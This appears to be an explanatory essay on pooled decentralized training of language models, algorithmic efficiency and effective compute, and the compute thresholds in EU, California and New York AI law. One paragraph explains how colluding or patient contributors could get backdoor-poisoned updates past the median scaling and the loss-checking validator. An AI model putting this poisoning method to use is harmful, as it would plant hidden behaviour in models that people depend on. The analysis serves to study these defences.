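Pooled runs can tolerate absent contributors. During the Pluralis-8B run, machines joined 669 times and left 607 times, and the model's loss stayed close to that of a comparison model trained in a data centre. In smaller experiments, Avraham and colleagues found that training got worse only when fewer than about 85% of machines took part in the step that combines their work. Training recovered fully once the software dropped the failing machines. Covenant kept more people ready than it needed so that someone could quickly replace anyone who left. On average, 24.4 people submitted updates and 16.9 had theirs used.

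### One faulty update among twenty

A contributor who sends bad updates can do much more damage than one who leaves. In a Covenant round, each contributor sends the changes that their copy of the model has learned. The software averages these and applies the result to everyone's copy. Suppose that 19 contributors would each move a parameter by 1 in the right direction, while a broken machine sends $-1{,}000$. The average is

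$$\frac{19 - 1{,}000}{20} \approx -49.$$

One machine out of twenty has moved the parameter 49 units in the wrong direction, because a mean has a breakdown point of zero.

Lidin and colleagues limit this damage by scaling each contributor's update relative to the median size before averaging. If the faulty update shrinks to $-1$, the average becomes $(19-1)/20 = 0.9$, and the model learns almost as much as it would without the fault. The contributor's influence then roughly matches their share.

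The project also checks whether updates help. A validator, a program that scores submissions, measures the loss on a small sample of text before and after applying a contributor's update. It also compares the improvement on the text it assigned to that contributor with the improvement on other text, which helps detect copied work. Since the validator tests only some contributors each round, it keeps a running ranking of their reliability.

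These measures are better suited to catching broken machines than patient attackers. Scaling limits an update's size but not its direction, so many colluding contributors could still steer the average. An attacker might also train on documents that contain a backdoor, and the resulting updates could still improve the loss on ordinary text and so pass the test. With a 5% share of a round, such a contributor could supply far more poisoned documents than the 250 that sufficed in the gibberish experiments, although averaging might weaken their effect.

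### Adding processors and multiplying their output

My processor adds operations to a run, while a better training method makes every operation more useful. If $C$ is the number of operations and $q$ measures how efficiently the method uses them, a model's quality depends roughly on *effective compute*:

$$E = q \times C.$$

Suppose one engineer finds a way to raise $q$ by 1%. In a run of $10^{26}$ operations, the improvement is equivalent to adding $10^{24}$ operations, as many as ten thousand processors like mine would supply in a month. It lowers the reducible loss by about 0.05%. The laboratory can use the method again in its next run, and if that run is ten times as large, the same 1% will match a month of computation by a hundred thousand processors. A programming mistake that wastes 1% of the operations has an equally large effect in the opposite direction.

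When two factors multiply, we can't divide the credit between them as we could if they added. If a laboratory doubles both its computing power and its efficiency, its effective compute, which is the product of the two, rises from 1 to 4. Either change alone would have added 1, but together they add 3, and the extra unit can't be credited to either one separately. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) reports that the number of operations needed to train an image classifier to a fixed standard fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019. Over the same period, the original version of Moore's law would have made hardware 11 times as efficient, and the two gains multiply to a factor of 484.

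Ho and colleagues tried to measure how fast methods are improving now. They estimated how much additional computing power raises a model's score when the method stays the same, using three families of Llama models. They then treated any further improvement in frontier models as the result of better methods, which raised the score by about 0.297 a year. The computing power needed for a given score therefore falls each year by a factor of

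$$e^{0.297/0.168} \approx 6.$$

At that rate, better methods take about 18 seconds to make up for the loss of my processor, and the engineer's 1% is worth about two days of progress.

The score of the best models rose by about 0.55 a year in total, so on this estimate better methods accounted for a little over half of the improvement. The figure is very uncertain. The yearly factor ranged from 1, which means no improvement, to 50, depending on which Llama family was used.

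In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), now Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that better methods have dominated the recent growth in capabilities, though computing power is still "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers need it to test their ideas, so the two inputs to the product also affect each other.

Some of Kaplan's evidence comes from *reinforcement learning*, the later stage of training in which models practise tasks and software rewards good results. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of ability. A person who improves reinforcement learning can make a model considerably more capable without changing the loss in the scaling law.

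However, an engineer can't assume that a 1% improvement in a small test will be worth 1% in a large run. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which a design improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 at $10^{20}$ operations and by a factor of 4 at $10^{25}$. Other methods help only in small models. Someone else might also have found the same improvement a few months later, in which case the engineer's work only makes it available sooner.

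### Legal lines at $10^{25}$ and $10^{26}$ operations

Several laws use the amount of computing power used to train a model to decide which rules apply to it. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. The developer can challenge that presumption, and the European Commission can also apply the label to models below the threshold. California's law on frontier models, SB 53, sets its threshold at $10^{26}$ operations.

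New York passed its own law, the RAISE Act, in 2025 and then rewrote much of it to match California's. The final version covers models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, according to a summary by IRMI, a publisher of insurance reference material. The original version also required the computing power to have cost more than $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the final version takes effect on 1 January 2027.

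These rules create the sharp threshold that the scaling law lacks. If a training run has used exactly $10^{26}$ operations, California's law does not yet treat the model as a frontier model. One more month of my processor's work would bring the model under that definition, even though it would lower the reducible loss by 5 parts in 100 million and no user could tell the two versions apart.

My processor will almost never push the total across the line by accident. If a developer ignores the line and the final total is equally likely to fall anywhere between $0.5\times10^{26}$ and $1.5\times10^{26}$, the chance of this is one in a million. A developer who wants to avoid the rules can also stop early, and with an exponent of 0.05, using 10% less computing power raises the reducible loss by only about 0.5%.

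The strictest duties in both states also depend on revenue. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, they apply to "large" frontier developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. In principle, a single subscription could push a small company over this threshold. OpenAI's revenue is about a hundred times the threshold, so no individual customer will change its status.

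Better methods also make these compute thresholds a weaker guide to what a model can do. Kaplan reports that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than $10^{26}$ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the rules did not cover the Hugging Face break-in because they relied on that threshold alone. Since June, Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold to $10^{25}$, a change it expects to affect its own models more than most competitors'.

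Some proposed international agreements would also rely on monitoring large clusters. A commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) suggests that, given Anthropic's figures, secret projects are easier than the designers of one such plan assumed. Another commenter replies that this depends on how much computing power the most dangerous abilities require.

If methods became six times as efficient each year, a fixed share of today's computing power would matter more over time. After three years, developers could match a model that now takes $10^{26}$ operations with about $4.6\times10^{23}$, slightly less than Covenant's contributors have already pooled. My processor would need almost eight years of such gains before it could match that model in a month. If methods didn't improve at all, which is the bottom of the range that Ho and colleagues found, neither would ever happen.
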